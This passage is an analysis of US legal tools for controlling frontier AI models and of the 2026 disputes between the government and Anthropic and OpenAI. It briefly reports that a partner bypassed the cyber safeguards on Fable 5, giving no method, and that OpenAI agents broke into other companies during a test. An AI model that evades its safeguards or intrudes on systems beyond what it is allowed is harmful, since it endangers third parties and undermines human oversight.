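Most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed on 30 September 2025 for about six weeks, until a law passed in November extended them to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence act then extended them to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law extended them again to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the spending law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

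In the first week of December, the DPA was in force but due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that members of Congress expected another stopgap to fund the government into February or March. Such a law could extend the DPA, as the last one did. If the DPA lapses again, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though existing ones continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A reporting duty based on section 705 would also lose its legal basis. A few provisions never expire, including section 708, which allows government-approved agreements between companies.

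Congress may narrow Title I when it passes a longer renewal. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents often declare national emergencies, so this limit is weaker than it sounds. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit any control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A scheme to ration chips according to safety could then last up to about 18 months. Some critics want Congress to go further. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties use a wartime law as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

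### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items, along with lists of restricted buyers and uses. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export, as Lawfare explains. This rule does not apply to permanent residents.

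The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a new licence requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it an "is informed" letter. In August 2022, it told the chipmaker Nvidia that sales of certain chips to China and Russia would now need a licence. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. It has traditionally used them to keep goods out of weapons programmes and away from foreign armed forces.

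In June 2026 the department sent such a letter to Anthropic about two finished models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to the provision of access to them. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the government's earlier supply-chain action against the company. A Harvard Law Review blog essay is more sceptical, and questions whether a company exports a hosted model at all when a customer abroad uses it, since the customer only sends a question and receives an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. The essay also points out that BIS itself has said potential access to technology is not a release. The department could not simply rely on its list of controlled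 items either, because the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era entry for model parameters in 2025.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited a section of the 2018 Act about emerging and foundational technologies. That section allows interim controls by letter, but only for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A court might have disagreed that review was unnecessary, but the department withdrew the restrictions within weeks.

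The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also limits the government, which cannot deprive anyone of property without fair procedure. That usually means notice, reasons and a chance to answer. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security rationale, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. President Barack Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, although the final decision stayed with the president. A developer could ask for the same. It would have few other arguments about procedure, because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies.

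None of this lets the department forbid Americans to train a model in America, but it could still damage a project so badly that this limit would matter little. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a letter about an unfinished model could bar them from working on it until BIS granted a licence. After the June letter, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A company in a hurry could move its foreign staff to other work and carry on, so the delay would depend on who worked there.

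### Publication and free speech

Export controls do not generally apply to software that its maker has published without restrictions. BIS can control access to an AI model that a company keeps on its own servers, but the model falls outside the rules once the company posts its parameters for anyone to download, even though this form of release is the hardest to reverse.

The exemption stems in large part from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to put it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that the source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which courts almost never allow. The court then withdrew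 the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

A model's parameters are harder to describe as speech than source code, which people can read and learn from. A frontier model's parameters are a huge set of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum argues that the case for restricting them is therefore stronger, because their only function is to control a computer. Someone who publishes a model could reply that researchers study parameters and build on them, much as programmers do with code. If a judge accepted even part of that reply, the government would have to show that the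 danger was serious and that it had restricted no more speech than necessary.

Training a model doesn't involve publishing anything, so the encryption cases help developers less at that stage. Rinehart quotes the legal scholar John Villasenor, who sees a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data. Even if courts accepted that argument, they might still uphold limits on training, because they allow many rules that regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect. A compute limit that applied regardless of what a model was trained to output would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the model.

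### Emergencies that come from abroad

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the president's main tool for economic sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents have relied on IEEPA in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976, according to the 2024 memorandum.

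Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA to require American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report any that might be training powerful models for cyberattacks. A president could go further and forbid a US developer to sell its model abroad until the model had passed a safety evaluation. That would give the government considerable influence over companies that earn much of their income overseas. But the Texas company has no foreign investors, suppliers or customers, so the government would have no transaction to prohibit.

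IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", an exception that Congress widened in 1988 and 1994. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers a model's parameters. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, partly because of this exception. In 2024 Congress pursued the same aim with an explicit law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025, despite the objection that it violated free speech.

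On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. The Act allows the president to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include taxing them. The ruling did not affect the president's power to block or prohibit foreign transactions, which an AI restriction would use. The legal basis for banning the sale of a dangerous model abroad is therefore largely unchanged, but a president could no longer use IEEPA to charge developers a fee for foreign sales.

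The ruling also matters for laws other than IEEPA. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift power generation away from coal. Halting the training of frontier models would be such a decision because so much investment depends on it, and a phrase from 1950 about allocating facilities is not obviously clear permission. The three dissenters in the tariff case argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but that view would do little to support an order about training inside the United States.

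### Closing a data centre

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government close or take over radio stations once the president has proclaimed a war or a national emergency. The section does not require a foreign connection. It also covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added the words about navigation in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could steer by signals from the ground.

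Computers emit radiation in that range, and an AI system running on them might be able to guide a ship or an aircraft. On this reading, the president could shut down the data centre in Texas. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum says the definition could arguably cover most computers and data centres used for AI, but that such a use is unlikely because no president has tried it and nobody knows whether a court would agree. A judge could easily decide that Congress meant only radio beacons. The major questions doctrine would make that conclusion even easier to reach, since the same reading would let a president shut down nearly every computer in the country.

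The government would also have to pay for a data centre it took over, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation for private property taken for public use, and section 606 provides for it too. A company that only had to stop a training run would have a weaker claim, because it would keep its chips and its model. Courts would weigh the size of its loss, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Under that test, the government usually owes no compensation for banning a dangerous activity. A developer might have a stronger claim if officials seized its model or published its methods, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. The government can usually still act if it pays afterwards, but compensating a frontier developer could cost many billions of dollars.

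### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can also set terms as a customer. A federal procurement law lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and courts have usually accepted conditions with a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. Officials already use contracts for wider purposes. For example, anyone who sells refrigerators to a federal agency has to track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could bar contractors from releasing a powerful model until an auditor had approved it, or from training one without following certain safety practices.

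The 2024 memorandum predicted that courts would apply a lenient standard and uphold a safety clause in AI contracts, but they may be less lenient if the clause governs a company's whole business. When Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts refused to enforce the rule, partly because it had too little to do with efficient purchasing. A rule on the quality of the AI models that the government buys would be fairly safe from such a ruling, but one on models that the company never offers to the government would be more like the vaccine requirement.

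A company can avoid any of these conditions by giving up government work. The government could still reach such companies through a contract clause that forbids its contractors to do business with developers that ignore the safety rules. The largest cloud providers hold federal contracts and also supply compute to frontier developers, so the clause could cut off a training run that the government has no power to ban. According to the memorandum, the idea is novel and aggressive but would probably hold up in court.

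The government can also use its power as a buyer to weaken safeguards. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all Defense Department AI contracts include, within 180 days, language permitting "any lawful use". This requirement conflicted with Anthropic's ban on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Contract terms depend on the priorities of whoever runs the purchasing department, and a new administration can rewrite them without asking Congress.

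### Unfair practices and industry studies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without a national emergency or a foreign buyer. Section 5 of its founding law forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that publishes a safety policy and secretly ignores it could violate the ban on deceptive practices even if nobody suffers physical harm.

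The FTC has built detailed requirements from these few words before. Over many years it sued companies with poor data security, arguing that carelessness with customers' data was unfair. Most cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. In several others, companies had to delete models they had built with improperly collected data. The Institute for Law & AI memorandum suggests that the commission could treat frontier developers the same way and, case by case, create something like a licensing system. The law covers likely injuries as well as past ones, so the FTC could act before any harm occurred.

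The FTC would find it hard to identify consumers harmed by a training run. A model that nobody outside the company uses can injure customers only if something goes wrong, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge that this was likely. That argument is stronger than it was in 2024, because in July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, rather than through a product on sale. The FTC would also have to prove its case against one company at a time, while that company's rivals carried on. Commentators quoted in the memorandum call section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, in which the agency has little experience.

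Section 6(b) of the same law lets the FTC demand confidential business information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 it questioned seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. It could also use this power to ask how developers test models before internal use, and unlike section 705 of the DPA, the power does not expire every few months. But the commission may not want to use it this way. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI.

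### Acting without a law

A president who found all these powers too weak might order a developer to stop, relying on the Constitution for authority. President Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. The DPA then let the government requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress. The requisition power expired in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so a president today has less law to rely on than Truman did.

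Lawyers still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Jackson placed the seizure in the weakest group because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such disputes. Congress has so far been silent on stopping a training run, so a president's power to order it would be uncertain, and the major questions doctrine would be an additional obstacle.

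An unlawful order can still have an effect while the courts consider it. The government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before it lost in court. A frontier developer that obeyed a similar order for that long would lose more time than Anthropic did when it delayed its pretraining run by six weeks.

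## What happened when Washington used these powers in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration used its purchasing and export powers against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use Claude. In June the White House wanted Anthropic to repair the safeguards on its newest model or withdraw it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

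American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

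Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a meeting in December, that the military would call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

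On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

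Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat.

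OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to staff published by the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Whether or not those safeguards were adequate, Anthropic had lost a customer to a competitor by keeping its limits.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws that let the Pentagon keep untrustworthy technology out of its systems. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared attacks through imported components, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

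| | Section 3252 (the 2010 law) | Section 4713 (the 2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
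| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | The designation under this law is void | The Pentagon may remove Claude and ban it from contractors' work for the department |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo Michael had written three days after the announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could use hidden access to disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no access to models once the military had installed them, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such tampering. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed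 the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company notice and a hearing. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. Anthropic lost a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin had temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and her final judgment made the block permanent, as The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier.

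The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

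Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her argument that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of that kind. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the Pentagon's continued negotiations after Amodei had criticised it in public. The majority in Washington concluded that the quarrel was about contract terms and not speech. Lin thought the negotiations showed that officials did not really fear sabotage and wanted to make an example of a critic. Her explanation accounts better for Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even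 those unrelated to the military, because a department that merely disliked a contract had no need for such a ban. The Washington case concerned a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a dispute over terms could more plausibly explain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The administration argued that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

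Until the court decides, the Pentagon's ban stands, though it does not apply to the rest of the federal government. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but nobody has settled whether that includes software that runs on Claude in the background, such as an accounting program. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. Investors were less worried, and Anthropic's reported valuation rose above $900 billion while the lawsuits continued.

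### The June shutdown

Claude Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards that block such work. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested the safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Department agencies had approved the launch only days before it, people close to the matter told the Financial Times, whose story The Irish Times republished as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

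At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The licence requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

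Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and a single foreign user could have put it in breach. So it switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

The letter gave no reason for the restriction, but Sacks offered one on social media the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'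 triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who also blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

The partner was Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Amazon's researchers first reported their findings to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials on the day of the letter, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general.

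Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and Anthropic found that other companies' public models could identify them too. It said the government had described its evidence only verbally. The company argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so it had tried to make the gaps small or hard to find and to watch for people using them. It said that recalling every model with such a gap would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that nobody can fully fix such weaknesses.

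Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another motive. Officials were reportedly worried that someone had given China a way to access Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how the White House found out. This explanation fits the letter better, because Lutnick restricted Mythos even though the reported weakness was in Fable, and he cited a rule about the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But neither explanation fully justifies applying the restriction to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

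Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington over the weekend, and its staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. On 26 June the department let the company resume supplying Mythos to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

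Neither Lutnick's post nor Anthropic's announcement, as Gold quotes them, mentioned a test that Fable had passed or a change that the company had made. Other developers could learn little from the episode about how to avoid the same treatment. The department can still restrict the models again at any time by sending a new letter.

### The request to OpenAI

In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI said in a statement that Gold quotes that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

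A request of this kind is quicker and less disruptive than an export control, because the company can plan a limited release instead of withdrawing a model that people already use. It also gives outsiders less to examine, because a request does not have to cite a law as a licence requirement does. A company or customer can challenge a licence requirement in court, but it is hard to sue over a request that the company has agreed to. OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to agree because Anthropic had lost its two best products overnight that same month.

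### Is answering a prompt from abroad an export?

Lutnick's letter required a licence to "export" the models, and Rozenshtein considers three things this could cover. The first is the models' parameters, the clearest case of controlled technology. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and almost none of its users.

The government could instead treat particular answers from a model as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention any type of answer. The department's view that potential access is not a release would also make it hard to restrict answers the models had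 not yet given.

The letter's effect on customers depended on the broadest theory, that any use of the model from abroad is an export. The government's best argument for this theory is that a rival can distill the model, copying much of its ability by asking it a huge number of questions, so access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not the machine-readable version of a program, even though an engineer with patience can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model an export.

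Members of Congress appear to have had similar doubts about the existing law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such use.

Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question. Judging by the arguments so far, the government would find it much harder to defend its restriction on customers, which caused most of the disruption, than its restriction on foreign employees who handle the parameters.

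### Did the government single out Anthropic?

The Irish Times reported that the government did not restrict OpenAI's models in June, although they had shown comparable abilities. Toner said officials should expect similar capabilities from OpenAI's and Google's models. Hegseth added to the suspicion of bias when he welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever". Rozenshtein notes that the letter could look to Anthropic like another step in a vindictive campaign.

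Administration officials said the controls had nothing to do with the earlier quarrel. Several facts support this. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, not from a political opponent. Officials said from the start that a fix could end the dispute, and they lifted the controls after 18 days. The Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models in June, despite Hegseth's remark. The request to OpenAI also shows the White House was willing to hold back a competitor's model. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable, that refusal could explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request.

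The unequal treatment is therefore clearer than the motive. Companies have to worry about it either way, because officials had published no standard for predicting which models they would restrict. Fable was restricted even though the department's own testers had approved it.

The September ruling raises the same problem for companies that sell to the government. The National Law Review points out that many ordinary products would meet the majority's test. A software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" its product. Officials could not ban every such supplier, so they would have to choose which ones to ban, and they might pick those they disliked.

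Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, made this argument to the appeals court in October. They wrote that the ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warned that companies would hesitate to add safeguards if each one could lead to a designation. That would give a developer in a race one more reason to leave safeguards out. Anthropic argued in its own petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

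The Pentagon's defenders reply that a military cannot rely on a product whose maker may prevent it from working as ordered, even for good reasons. The majority found that fear reasonable, and thought a complete break was justified because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank close to Trump also supports the Pentagon and has used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against the company.

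Another reply is that the courts can stop abuses. Lin blocked the February measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, before they did most of the damage the company feared. Courts offer less protection against export controls, which can shut down a product within hours and which judges have less power to review, and even less against informal requests.

Both sides in the June dispute accepted that government should have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic said in its statement on the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if officials are going to switch frontier models on and off. Such a law could make officials give their reasons and apply the same test to every company, though someone would still have to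 judge whether a weakness was serious.

### The cost to defenders and allies

A model that finds security flaws is useful both to attackers and to the people who repair software. In April, Anthropic began supplying an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work, before attackers could get similar models. The June shutdown interrupted the work of organisations that had moved to the new version. Although the letter did not mention American defenders, they lost access along with foreign ones.

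Foreign governments had just begun to use the models. The European Commission had recently gained access, and it said after the letter that they brought significant benefits for cyberdefence as well as serious risks. Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because they cut off allies just as those allies were supposed to be strengthening their defences. The controls may also have delayed the repair the government wanted. Security experts said fixing such a weakness would take weeks of research, and Anthropic's foreign researchers could not work on either model without a licence.

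Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos during those weeks. The government could also argue that a short interruption was reasonable if, as Sacks claimed, the weakness was serious enough to make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the shutdown protected very little, because attackers could use those models instead.

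### Did any of this slow the race?

The three interventions changed who could use certain models, but none limited training. Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals to access two finished models. Anthropic could still train the models' successors, and its American staff could still use both models in their research. Losing foreign colleagues' help may have slowed some projects, but officials lifted the controls before that could have much effect.

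Anthropic lost sales. It earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so the 18 days were about a tenth of the period when a new model is most valuable. But customers who could not use Fable could turn to OpenAI or Google, so the order mostly moved business to Anthropic's competitors. This fits Gan's model, in which delaying one developer does little to slow the rest.

Limiting a release can make the race harder to observe. If OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners, it could still use the model in its own research, while competitors and the public would know less about what the model could do. A government that restricts releases but not internal use may therefore prolong the hidden development that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

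## How far do voluntary agreements bind AI companies?

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, Trump signed an order that relied on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord on safety controls. Neither includes a penalty for companies that decline to take part.

### The June order

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the narrower version he signed on 2 June (Fortune, 2026).

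That version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The public does not know what the tests contain or what result brings a model under the order. Developers can ask the government about a model still under development, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside the definition.

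The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that the government helps choose and that receive the model early so they can fix their software. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for handling one that officials find dangerous. It also states that its review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits to develop or release a model.

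The Commerce Department already had an office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, when the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major models before and after release, and those agreements are voluntary too. Under the June order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, makes the final decision on which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that such work belongs in a civilian agency, where outsiders can see and question it.

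### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with the large developers the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. A covered model is reportedly one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. One person briefed on the meeting told Nolan (2026), for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A month later, one person in the industry described the definition to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". People in the industry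 still did not know whom to approach, who would review a model or which models counted.

Officials reportedly want models as close to launch as possible, so a review would begin after training and perhaps after months of internal deployment. Under one reported provision, during the review the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own staff would have limited use of it. If officials applied this strictly, the developer could lose up to 30 days of the model's help with research, a loss that competitors could avoid by not submitting their models.

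The framework leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw these once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models. Some makers of open models don't welcome the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

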